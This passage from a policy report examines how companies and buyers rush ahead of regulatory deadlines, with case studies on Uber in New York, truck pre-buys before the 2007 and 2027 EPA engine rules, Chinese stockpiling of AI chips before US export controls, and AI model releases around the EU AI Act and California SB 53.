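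The price for the last 40 percent of Aramco was $2 billion, which Time's *FAISAL AND OIL Driving Toward a New World Order* describes as payment for almost all the companies' facilities. An owner who expects the state to pay for the wells but not for the oil beneath them risks less by drilling and still has a reason to pump quickly. If Aramco's owners expected such terms in the early 1970s, that could help explain why the company kept expanding under the threat of nationalization, which usually discourages investment.

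## Ride-hailing growth before New York's licence cap

Aramco's owners could only prepare for whatever the Saudi government decided. A company whose customers vote can also try to change the law by growing so large that politicians hesitate to restrict it. Uber defeated a proposed limit on its growth in New York City in 2015. In 2018, when there were far more ride-hailing cars on the road, the city imposed a stricter limit but let every existing car stay.

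### The cap the city dropped in 2015

Uber's app connects passengers with drivers, who mostly use their own cars. In New York each car needs a for-hire vehicle licence from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission. The number of yellow taxis was fixed at 13,587, but the commission had no power to limit for-hire licences. In *Testimony of Meera Joshi* (2015), the commission's chair counted nearly 63,000 for-hire vehicles, up 66 percent in four years. About 25,000 of them got their trips through apps, and the commission was issuing roughly 2,000 new licences a month.

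On 23 June 2015, two council members announced a bill to slow this growth while the city studied traffic. Under the bill, dispatch companies with more than 500 cars could add only 1 percent to their fleets, while the smallest could add 15 percent. According to 100 Percent Bronx's *Transportation Committee set to hear legislation next week* (2015), the bill measured each company's size as of 15 June. That was eight days before the announcement, so a company couldn't get a larger allowance by adding cars afterwards.

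Uber added a "De Blasio" view to its app, named after Mayor Bill de Blasio, which showed no available cars and warned riders that the bill would cause this, according to Engadget's *New York City halts its plan to slow down Uber* (2015). Its television advertisements claimed that the bill would destroy 10,000 jobs. Business Insider reported that Uber also offered free rides to a rally at City Hall and sent mail to the constituents of council members who backed the cap. Governor Andrew Cuomo also opposed the bill.

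The city dropped the cap on 22 July, the day before the council was due to vote. In return, Uber agreed to share more data for a four-month traffic study and to "maintain its approximate current rate of growth", as Mays (2015) reports in *De Blasio Drops Plan to Cap Uber's Growth, For Now*. Council staff insisted that the bill would have passed, according to WNYC's *Uber and City Broker an 11th Hour Deal* (2015). City officials said they could revive the cap if Uber broke the agreement, but it was unclear whether they would still have the votes.

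### Three years of growth

| Date | Licensed for-hire vehicles | App trips per day |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | nearly 63,000 | about 100,000 |
| 2016 | 67,484 | 253,864 |
| 2017 | 82,794 | 435,337 |
| June 2018 | 107,435 | 600,601 |
| August 2018, when the cap began | about 115,000 | |
| August 2019 | 120,126 | nearly 770,000 (March) |

The figures for 2016 to June 2018 come from the commission's *2018 TLC Factbook* (2018), whose trip counts cover services with more than 10,000 trips a day. *An Earnings Standard for New York City's Independent Contractor App-dispatched FHV Drivers* (Parrott, 2019) gives the 2015 trip figure. The 2015 vehicle count includes green taxis, which the later counts leave out, so the fleet grew somewhat more than the table suggests. The August 2018 figure is an estimate from the city's later report on how much the fleet grew under the cap.

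The fleet grew faster after the 2015 deal. It gained about 5,000 vehicles in the first half of 2015, an annual rate of about 10,000, and more than 15,000 between the 2016 and 2017 counts. Those totals include Uber's rivals, so they don't show whether Uber kept its promise.

### The cap of August 2018

The council's speaker released a new package of bills on 27 July 2018, according to The Star's *NYC City Council to consider pause in granting Uber licenses* (2018). De La Hoz (2018) reports in *City Council Passes Cap on For-Hire Vehicles* that the council approved the cap by 39 votes to 6 on 8 August. De Blasio signed it on 14 August and it took effect at once, so drivers had 18 days' notice from the package's release and six from the vote.

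The New York City Council's *L.L. 2018/147* (2018) barred the commission from issuing new for-hire licences for twelve months, with exceptions mainly for wheelchair-accessible vehicles and for drivers already in long lease-to-own contracts. The commission still had to renew existing licences. Owners could also replace an old car and keep the licence, according to the commission's notice *No new FHV vehicle licenses for one year* (2018). The commission published that notice on the day of the vote, telling anyone who wanted an ordinary licence to apply before the law took effect and promising to process those applications.

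The commission received 7,434 applications in the six days between the vote and the signing, AFP reported. In a City of New York press release, the bill's sponsor had put normal growth at 2,000 vehicles a month, or about 400 in six days. The jump was clearly very large, though this comparison exaggerates it because not every application leads to a licence. On the day before the signing, hundreds of drivers queued in the rain outside an Uber office in Queens (Alfaro, 2018, *Uber and Lyft Drivers Rush to Register Cars Ahead of City's New Cap*).

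The drivers' decision was easy. They could keep a licence indefinitely if they applied in time, but would probably get nothing if they were even a day late. In the decision rule, g was close to 1 and s was close to 0. The law was almost certain after the vote, and filing an application cost little compared with buying and running a car.

As a result, the fleet kept growing for nine months under the freeze. The city issued around 15,000 new licences by May 2019, over 96 percent of them from applications that drivers had started before the freeze, according to the commission and the Department of Transportation's *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York's For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019). At most about half of these licences came from the six-day rush, and the rest went to drivers who had applied before the vote. The fleet grew by only 5,000 because other owners let their licences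 lapse. By August 2020 it had fallen to 110,430, partly because of the pandemic, according to the commission's *August 2020 FHV License Review Report and Determination* (2020).

### How a company's size can change the law

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the legal scholars Pollman and Barry (2017) describe businesses for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Such a company often starts in a legal grey area and grows quickly before regulators respond, aiming to become what Pollman and Barry call "too big to ban". If regulators then try to restrict it, the company asks its users to pressure politicians.

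Growth can help the company in three ways. Legislators may abandon the law because many voters would miss the service. If they pass it anyway, officials may struggle to enforce it against thousands of people who depend on the company. Legislators who expect this difficulty may set more lenient terms for whatever already exists.

Suppose a small company faces a 50 percent chance of a law that would leave it with 20 percent of its business. On average, it can expect to keep 60 percent of its business (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20). If growing cuts the chance of the law to 30 percent, that rises to 76 percent. If the chance stays at 50 percent but the company's growth helps it win terms that let it keep 90 percent, the average rises to 95 percent. In this example, the company gains more from gentler terms than from making the law less likely.

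Uber made the law less likely in 2015 and benefited from lenient terms in 2018. One reason for those terms was that drivers, not Uber, had bought most of the cars. Parrott estimates that running a car cost a driver about $22,000 a year, and 60 percent of app drivers worked full time. The council wanted to help drivers, so it could hardly take away their licences, and letting drivers keep them also preserved Uber's fleet. The case offers little evidence about enforcement, because the city never tried to remove cars that were already licensed.

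The cap was weak because it spared those cars. The city's model predicted that holding licences at their August 2018 number would reduce for-hire traffic in the busiest part of Manhattan by only 4 percent during the evening peak. Limiting the time that both old and new cars spent there without passengers would reduce it by 21 percent. The commission adopted this limit in August 2019 with its *Notice of Promulgation* (2019), but Uber sued, and a state judge struck it down that December, before it took effect.

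### How growth helped Uber's opponents

By 2018, ride-hailing's growth had also strengthened the case for a cap. App drivers spent over 40 percent of their working time without a passenger, and Parrott puts their median earnings in October 2017 at $13.70 an hour after expenses. Average weekday traffic in Midtown Manhattan had slowed from 6.1 miles an hour in 2010 to 4.3 in 2018, although ride-hailing wasn't the only cause. At the signing, De Blasio called the growth a "very cynical plan to oversaturate this city" (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor de Blasio Holds Public Hearing and Signs For-Hire Vehicles Legislation*, 2018).

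In 2015 Uber campaigned as a source of jobs for drivers, but in 2018 the drivers' low pay was one of the main arguments against the company. Drivers who already had a licence could also gain from a cap, because it limited competition. The companies had therefore recruited a large group of people with some reason to support the restriction.

Pollman and Barry think mobilizing users could make it easier for ordinary people to take part in politics, but they see a danger when a company's interests differ from the public's. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is more favourable and argues that such companies' lawbreaking can create opportunities for democratic feedback. New York's voters got a second chance to respond, but only after the fleet had grown by tens of thousands of cars.

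### Whether Uber grew to influence the law

Ordinary demand can explain most of the growth between 2015 and 2018. Daily app trips rose 137 percent from 2016 to 2018, while the number of licensed cars rose 59 percent. The apps gained about 347,000 trips a day and yellow taxis lost about 63,000, so most of the new trips didn't come from yellow taxis.

The companies also had a commercial reason to put too many cars on the road. More idle cars meant shorter waits, which attracted riders, and the companies paid little for the idle time because drivers supplied the cars and earned nothing between trips. Any app competing for riders would have had the same incentive even if no cap were expected.

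Investors' money helped Uber expand and keep fares low. Wired described Uber's price cuts in 2014 as a strategy to become too big to ban. But Parrott estimates that Uber and Lyft made considerable profits in New York in 2017 and 2018, so investors were probably not covering losses there by then. Investors may have paid for earlier growth and the 2015 campaign.

Applications for new licences had already risen 31 percent in early 2017, more than a year before the council released its package (Brown, 2017, *New York City Is Seeing a Huge Surge in For-Hire Car Applications*). Some companies or drivers may have expected the 2015 proposal to return, but the vehicle counts don't show whether growth came from that expectation or from demand. A better test would compare New York with a similar city where nobody expected a cap. The six-day rush is much clearer evidence of anticipation, though by drivers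 rather than companies.

### Places where early growth was not enough

In Austin, Texas, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum in May 2016 to avoid the city's fingerprint checks for drivers. They won only 44 percent of the vote and left within days. They returned a year later, after the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules. Their early growth hadn't won over Austin's voters, but they could still appeal to the state.

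Uber stopped operating in Hungary in July 2016 and in Denmark in April 2017, in both cases after a new national law, and it had no higher legislature to turn to. It returned to both countries years later by working with licensed taxi companies. These cases show that a head start of about two years may not be enough, although Uber was much smaller there than in New York and a larger company might have survived. An AI company facing an act of Congress would also have no higher legislature to turn to, though it could still go to court.

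### What the cap did to newcomers

The freeze made licences scarce, and more owners renewed them. The share of licences that lapsed at renewal fell from roughly 33 percent before the freeze to between 25 and 28 percent in its first nine months. The commission then extended the freeze beyond its original twelve months.

New drivers could no longer license their own car, so they mostly had to rent one from someone who held a licence. Rents typically exceeded $400 a week, or about $21,000 a year, according to the commission's *February 2024 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2024). The Riverdale Press reports in *Drivers call for emergency hearings after rushed vote* that a drivers' group complained of "predatory" behaviour by rental companies, but the commission replied that rents had changed little since before the freeze.

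A new app company could still sign up drivers who already had licences, but it had to compete for them with Uber. Uber planned to use bonuses to recruit drivers from traditional car services, according to Chauffeur Driven. The existing apps could keep growing by using the same cars more. Their daily trips rose 15 percent between August 2019 and February 2020. Of the four large app companies operating in 2018, only Uber and Lyft remained by 2024. The freeze may not be the reason, because the city had also introduced minimum pay for drivers and the pandemic had cut daily trips by about four-fifths at its worst.

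### The electric-car rush of 2023

On 19 October 2023 the commission began offering unlimited licences for electric cars. It had received 1,746 applications by the evening of 8 November, according to Streetsblog NYC (2023), or roughly 87 a day. That evening a judge ordered the commission to stop accepting applications at 9 a.m. on Monday 13 November. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' group, had sued because it feared more cars would reduce drivers' incomes.

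The next day, drivers crowded into a licensing brokerage in Queens (The City, 2023). Applications reached about 7,000 by Friday evening (Newsday, *NYC sees flood of electric vehicle for-hire license requests*). The final total was about 9,700, of which some 8,100 led to licences (citymeetings.nyc, *Implementation and impact of the Green Rides EV for-hire vehicle license program*, 2024). Nearly 8,000 applications had therefore arrived in less than five days, a number that would have taken three months at the earlier pace.

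This is stronger evidence than the 2018 rush that a deadline can cause haste, because the same licence had already been available to drivers for three weeks. The commission blamed the lawsuit for making the fleet grow much faster than planned. The total fleet rose from 95,396 in February 2023 to 107,636 a year later. But without the lawsuit, drivers could have kept applying, and the number of new cars might eventually have been higher.

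Individual drivers received 93 percent of the new licences. Thousands of applicants were already driving for hire, and the commission thinks many wanted to stop renting cars. The 2018 freeze had kept these drivers from licensing their own cars, which probably made the 2023 rush larger.

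## Stocking up before a deadline: trucks in 2006 and AI chips since 2020

New York's drivers rushed for licences they might never have had another chance to get. American trucking companies faced a milder deadline in 2007, when new engine standards made trucks more expensive but didn't stop anyone from buying them. Many companies seem to have bought early and then bought less, so the rush mostly changed when they bought. Chinese technology companies have also stocked up on AI chips before US export controls took effect. They couldn't count on buying the same chips later, and the ones they received in time kept working afterwards.

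### Why buyers wanted the old engines

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set new pollution limits for heavy diesel engines, starting with model year 2007. It cut the limit on soot by 90 percent and the limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, by more than 90 percent, though manufacturers could phase in the nitrogen oxide limit until 2010. Both limits applied only to new engines, so owners could keep driving their existing trucks.

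The EPA expected the standards to add $3,230 to a truck's price and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins 2017, *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*). Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Many trucking firms were also unfamiliar with the new exhaust technology and may have trusted the old engines more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company plans to replace a truck in mid-2007 and expects the price to rise by $8,000. If it buys a $110,000 truck six months early, it pays about $3,850 in interest at 7 percent a year and loses perhaps $2,000 of use left in the old truck, so it saves $2,150. Buying two years early would cost $15,400 in interest alone, so a company with newer trucks should wait. Such a rush is limited because it attracts only buyers who would soon have bought anyway.

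Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins build a model in which a company buys a truck if

∫₀ᵀ (P − C(t))e^(−rt) dt ≥ M.

Here P is what the truck earns from freight at each moment, C(t) is its running cost, which rises with age, T is its working life, r is the interest rate and M is the purchase price. If companies expect M to rise, they add trucks beforehand. The extra trucks push freight rates down until buying early at the lower price no longer brings an advantage, and the oldest trucks stop covering their costs and retire early. In the long run the size of the fleet depends on the new price, whether or not companies expected it, so each extra truck bought before the rule means one fewer bought afterward.

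### A surge and a slump of about the same size

To test this, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used monthly US sales from 1991 to 2015 of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest type, which includes most long-distance freight trucks. Their equation is

sales = β₁(GDP) + β₂(oil price) + year and month effects + Before + After + error,

where "Before" covers the seven months before July 2007, their date for the rule, and "After" the seven months following it. They estimate that companies bought about 4,450 extra trucks in each month before the rule and about 5,230 fewer in each month after it. Average sales over the whole period were 14,367 a month, so the surge was equal to nearly a third of normal sales. The two estimates are too close together to distinguish statistically, which fits the model.

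The estimated surge depends a lot on the window. With six months on each side instead of seven, it rises to about 7,400 trucks a month, and with five it falls to about 2,200. Oil prices rose 66 percent in 2007, and the equation can't fully separate their effect from the rule's.

A bigger problem is that this study counts January to June 2007 as "before", although the industry thought the rush was already over by then. In March 2007, Smith and Lockridge (2007) reported in *2007 Truck Market* that analysts estimated buyers had bought around 55,000 trucks early, moving purchases from 2007 into 2006. Sales reached 25,069 trucks in October 2006, according to FleetOwner's *Light/Medium Market* (2006). In the first half of 2007, they averaged only about 14,550 a month.

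The study can still find a surge in those quieter months because its equation includes a separate average for each year. This removes much of the contrast between a strong 2006 and a weak 2007, leaving mainly the fall in sales during 2007. The study is therefore good evidence that sales fell sharply around the time of the rule, but its count of trucks bought early is less reliable.

### The report that found no effect on jobs

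Truck manufacturers have cited the 2007 experience to argue that strict standards lead to job losses, because factories hire workers for the rush and dismiss them in the slump. Three groups that favour strict standards, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists, commissioned the consultancy ERM to examine that claim. *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022), the resulting report, compares heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks, which the rule didn't cover. It uses the same difference-in-differences method as the fishing study and treats the rule as starting in January 2007.

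| Outcome | Months on each side | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | 6 | +6% (not significant) | −5% (not significant) |
| Production, heavy vehicles | 6 | +65% | +7% (not significant) |
| Sales, Classes 4 to 8 | 6 | +38% | +3% (not significant) |
| Sales, Class 8 only | 6 | +49% | −11% (not significant) |
| Sales, Class 8 only | 12 | +45% | −23% |

The report's main finding about jobs doesn't contradict Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, who did not study employment. Factories can meet a temporary rush without hiring many people, and recruiting and training workers is expensive. In the report's data, employment changed by an average of 2 percent from one month to the next, and production by 14 percent. Stable employment is therefore weak evidence about whether customers bought early.

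The two studies do conflict on sales. Freeman and colleagues argue that a slump must follow a true rush, because buyers are only purchasing earlier than they otherwise would, and they find no significant slump for all heavy vehicles combined. But that total includes delivery vans and school buses, whose buyers had less reason to rush than freight companies, which make most of their profit from their trucks. For Class 8 trucks alone, the report's own twelve-month comparison shows a large surge followed by a large slump.

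Freeman and colleagues attribute that pattern to other causes, partly because of its timing. If early buying had caused the slump, it should have been strongest right after January, but it appears only in the second half of 2007. They also note that truck sales often fall before a recession, and one began around the start of 2008. Cooke (2022), an analyst at one of the groups that commissioned the report, adds in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic* that companies had put off buying trucks after the recession of the early 2000s, which could explain the surge.

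The recession probably explains some of the slump. The six-month gap is less puzzling than the report suggests, because dealers had stocked up on trucks with 2006 engines, according to Smith and Lockridge, and could keep selling them into 2007. Customers also typically wait two to six months for a truck after ordering it. Cars may also be a poor comparison. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins decided against using them because the economy affects car and truck sales differently, though Freeman and colleagues say the two followed similar trends beforehand.

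Other estimates differ widely. NERA, a consultancy, estimated that 119,000 Class 8 trucks were bought early over two years, according to Freeman and colleagues, while a study for the EPA found no early buying but a 15 percent drop in sales afterward. Cooke points out that the highest estimates came from studies that the industry paid for. The forecasting firm ACT Research did one of those studies. Its president, Kenny Vieth, dismissed the ERM report as nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022).

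Most likely, freight companies rushed to buy some tens of thousands of trucks early in response to the deadline in 2006, and both this rush and the approaching recession contributed to the slump.

Evidence of a rush is weaker for other standards. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production rose 20 to 23 percent in the six months before a standard took effect in October 2002, but Freeman and colleagues found lower sales than expected before and after that date. Neither Freeman and colleagues nor Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found a clear rush before the 2010 standard. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest that the 2007 rule was different because it was the most expensive and required the least familiar technology. They don't expect a rush before fuel-efficiency standards, because the fuel savings soon repay the buyer for the higher price.

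### Waiting for the 2027 rule

Truck buyers faced another deadline in 2027, but this time the government kept changing what the rule would cost. The standards that the EPA adopted under President Biden cut permitted nitrogen oxides by more than 80 percent. They also raised the required warranty from 100,000 miles to 450,000, according to Overdrive's *EPA won't delay 2027 NOx rule, but plans 'major changes'*. In late 2025 the EPA decided to keep the 2027 date but revise the terms. Vieth estimated that without the longer warranty the rule would add about $8,000 to the price of a truck instead of $25,000, as Lockridge (2026) reports in *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?*

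Around 2023, Foodliner, which runs its own fleet, began replacing trucks that it would normally have kept until 2027. "Somebody else can work through the bugs," its vice president told Lockridge. Pilot, a fuel and truck-stop company, ordered more trucks for 2026 so that it could order fewer in 2027. Both companies were planning the surge and slump in purchases that the model predicts. Analysts still expected only a small rush overall, because fleets had too many trucks left from 2023 and 2024 and little profit to spend.

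Truck orders picked up in 2026, rising 16 percent in June to 30,500 (Guthrie, 2026, *FTR*). By July, fleets were running out of time to reserve 2026 production slots (Menzies, 2026, *ECONOMIC TRUCKING TRENDS*). Freight rates were also at a record high that month, so the rule wasn't the only reason to order. The orders didn't immediately become sales, which in May were still 8 percent below the previous year's level (Abbott, 2026, *May Class 8 truck orders climb despite ongoing sales headwinds*).

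Supplier capacity limits how much companies can buy before a deadline, and here it ended the rush. By early September the 2026 production slots had sold out, as Fisher (2026) reports in *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*.

On 14 July, the EPA (2026) published its proposed changes. They would leave the nitrogen oxide limit in place but keep the shorter warranty and delay the longer useful-life requirements until 2030, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Manufacturers could also pay a penalty to temporarily keep selling engines that don't meet the standard. Fleets now had to guess both the price of a 2027 truck and the final terms of the rule. October orders were about half their usual level, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders* (2026).

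In November orders jumped to a record 57,100, although the EPA still hadn't settled the rule. Lockridge (2026), in *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November*, thinks some fleets gave up waiting. The average for October and November was much lower, at about 35,400. The 2026 slots were gone, so most of these buyers can't have been trying to beat the deadline. A firm date gave buyers a reason to hurry while they could still get an old engine, but the unsettled terms gave them a reason to wait once they couldn't.

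### Huawei and the 120-day warning

US export controls can block a chip sale unless the government grants a licence. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, had an early warning in May 2019, when the United States put it on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. According to its annual report, Huawei held inventories of 167.4 billion yuan (about $23 billion) at the end of that year, 73 percent more than a year earlier. That figure includes components, materials and finished goods, so it overstates the stock of chips.

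On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. It allowed 120 days to deliver chips already in production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei but kept delivering until 14 September. Chinese customers supplied 22 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2020 and 6 percent in the fourth, according to its quarterly reports.

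Huawei ran down its stock by selling many of these chips in phones. The market research firm Counterpoint estimated that Huawei's own processors had fallen to zero percent of the smartphone chip market by the third quarter of 2022. The early purchases had kept that business supplied for about two years.

### Nvidia's chips and the shrinking notice

A stock of AI chips in a data centre lasts longer, because the owner sells the use of the chips and keeps the chips. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips and stayed within the limits. Chinese buyers could see that the US government might restrict these chips too. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about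 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024.

The Commerce Department published new limits covering both chips on 17 October 2023, due to take effect about a month later. That would have been enough time to ship a lot of finished chips, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately. Nvidia disclosed the order in a filing the next day and said it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand was strong worldwide. It could sell the same chips elsewhere, so losing that month mainly hurt the Chinese buyers.

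Export rules let the government impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. It has used both letters and published rules, with very different amounts of notice.

| Product | Date of rule or letter | Official notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made to Huawei's designs | 15 May 2020 | 120 days, for chips in production |
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 26 August 2022 | None |
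| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 17 October 2023 | About a month, cut to 6 days |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2 December 2024 | 29 days |
| Nvidia H20 | 9 April 2025 | None |

Short official notice doesn't prevent stockpiling if buyers already expect the rule. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, since early that year. It also reported that China accounted for around 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. The controls came four months after the report. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had accumulated up to 13 million units, enough for 1.6 million of its own AI processors. If that is roughly right, buying this one component early let Huawei keep making new chips after the ban.

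Buyers of chipmaking machines also stocked up before Dutch export limits in 2023. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the dominant Dutch maker of advanced lithography machines, rose from 8 percent in the first quarter to 46 percent in the third. That December, China imported $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year before, according to Chinese customs data. ASML said it was partly catching up on old Chinese orders, so the coming limits don't explain the whole rise. Machines bought before the limits can produce chips for many years.

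### How much the H20 letter stopped

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the October 2023 limits. Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Fear of a ban was one likely reason, but demand for AI computing was also rising after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a popular model in January. Nobody has measured how much each contributed to the orders.

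The government's letter of 9 April 2025 required a licence at once. According to its accounts, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the letter in the quarter that ended on 27 April. Because it had no notice, it could not ship another $2.5 billion, about a third of the H20 sales it would otherwise have made that quarter. The $4.6 billion still exceeded Nvidia's average quarterly revenue from China the year before, which was about $4.3 billion for all products. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock and supplies it no longer expected to use.

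In July 2025 the administration said it would license the H20 again, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Some buyers had hurried to beat a restriction that the government later relaxed, as happened in the Phoenix Islands.

### When the slump pays the rush back

Suppose a company normally buys 10,000 machines a year but buys 15,000 this year because it expects a new rule. If the rule only raises the price slightly, the company can buy 5,000 next year and end up with 20,000, the same number as without the rush. If the rule bans further sales, the company ends up with 15,000 machines instead of the 10,000 it would have had. Sales fall after both rules, but the fall cancels the company's gain only in the first case.

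Sales figures can therefore be misleading, because similar drops can have different causes. Truck sales fell after 2007 because buyers had bought early, while TSMC's Chinese revenue fell after September 2020 because the law had stopped Huawei from buying, so the chips Huawei had already received were a real gain.

Even the truck rush had a lasting effect. Companies had only changed when they bought, but each truck bought early would pollute at the old rate for as long as it ran. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), the later version of the study, estimates that companies bought 31,164 trucks early, causing up to $118 million in environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck. Some of the damage may have been smaller than the raw emissions suggest, because the extra trucks pushed older and dirtier ones off the road. Whether a rush does lasting harm depends on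 what the law is trying to limit. The 2007 standards were meant to limit pollution, and the number of trucks sold was a poor measure of that.

The gain from stocking up on AI chips can last long after the deadline. In December 2024, more than a year after the United States stopped the sale of H800 chips to China, DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it reported training on 2,048 of them. It hasn't said whether it bought them early because it expected a ban. The chips do lose value as newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and a buyer that can't get the newer ones can't easily keep up with rivals elsewhere.

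An AI developer facing a halt on new training runs, such as the pause in the Sanders superintelligence bill, is closer to the chip buyers than to the trucking companies. If the law spares existing models, the developer gains by finishing one before the halt and gives up nothing later, because it couldn't have trained another during the halt anyway. If the law only made training more expensive, for instance by requiring a safety audit, developers might still bring some runs forward. They would then have less need to train replacements right after the law took effect, though any model that had skipped the audit could remain in use.

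## AI model releases around the start dates of AI laws

The Chinese companies stocked up on chips before a deadline. Two recent laws allow a rough test of whether AI developers also hurry to release models before a law applies. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws mostly require documents, safety tests and reports, so a developer could gain far less by releasing a model before they apply than by releasing one before a halt or a takeover.

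There is no clear sign that companies rushed to release models before either date. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the EU duties began, although releasing it a week earlier could have given the company until 2027 to comply.

### Two more years for models already on the EU market

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

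Under *Article 111* of the EU AI Act, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Releasing a model just before the 2025 deadline rather than just after it therefore gave a developer two extra years to comply, but only about one extra year without enforcement, because the EU's AI Office had no power to enforce the duties until August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission also promised that during the first year it would assume good faith from developers that had signed its voluntary code of practice, even if they hadn't yet carried out all of it, so signatories had little to fear from releasing a model just after the deadline.

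An extra year to comply would save a developer only a little paperwork. Leading developers often replace their best model within months, so the extra year can cover most of a model's commercial life, but the replacement would have to comply from its release.

The exemption is worth more if the replacement counts as the same model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that nothing the original developer does to the model afterwards creates a new model. Read literally, the guidelines would let a developer release a rough version before August 2025, keep improving it, and claim the 2027 deadline for every later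 version from the same pre-training run. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court might well reject that reading.

The same question has already come up over training-data summaries. As of August 2026, OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). If Sol is built on Luna, OpenAI may not owe a second summary. The lab intends to treat such models as separate anyway.

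The lab's wider findings suggest another reason not to hurry, which is that a developer gains almost nothing from an exemption if it expects to get away with publishing very little. The lab thought 20 models lacked a summary that was already due, and it found only one summary from a Chinese developer. It also judged most of the existing summaries too vague to be useful.

### One early sale can exempt a whole product

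Article 111 is much more generous to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system put on the market before the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The exemption has no end date except for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended these rules in July 2026, a company that has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit before the cut-off date can keep selling identical units without certification. For example, a company that sells one copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027, the day before the duties begin, can then sell ten thousand more, while a rival that launches a day later must comply in full. In the decision rule, g is close to 1 for the first company, and s is lower by the whole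 cost of compliance.

The exemption also discourages companies from improving old systems, because a redesign that makes a system fairer or more accurate may end its exempt status.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Their stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late.

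Systems on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the duties, and the amendment also moved that date from 2 August 2026 to the day the duties begin. This gives companies sixteen more months to launch a hiring system that is permanently exempt. Legislators could have removed the reward for launching early by delaying the duties but leaving the cut-off in 2026.

According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. A company that had rushed to release a hiring system before that deadline would have done so unnecessarily. But the Commission had proposed a delay the previous November, so many companies probably expected one by July. The period before the new deadline in December 2027 will be a better test of whether companies rush, if that date holds.

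The amendment is stricter about labelling AI-generated content. It gave systems released before 2 August 2026 four extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output, but required newer systems to add them immediately.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*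 (2025).

A developer that released a model on 31 December 2025 didn't have to publish such a report until it changed the model substantially. But an early release doesn't exempt a developer from the safety framework, because that duty applies to the company. The report is also easy to produce, because the law accepts a "system card", the document on abilities and risks that leading developers already publish with most major models.

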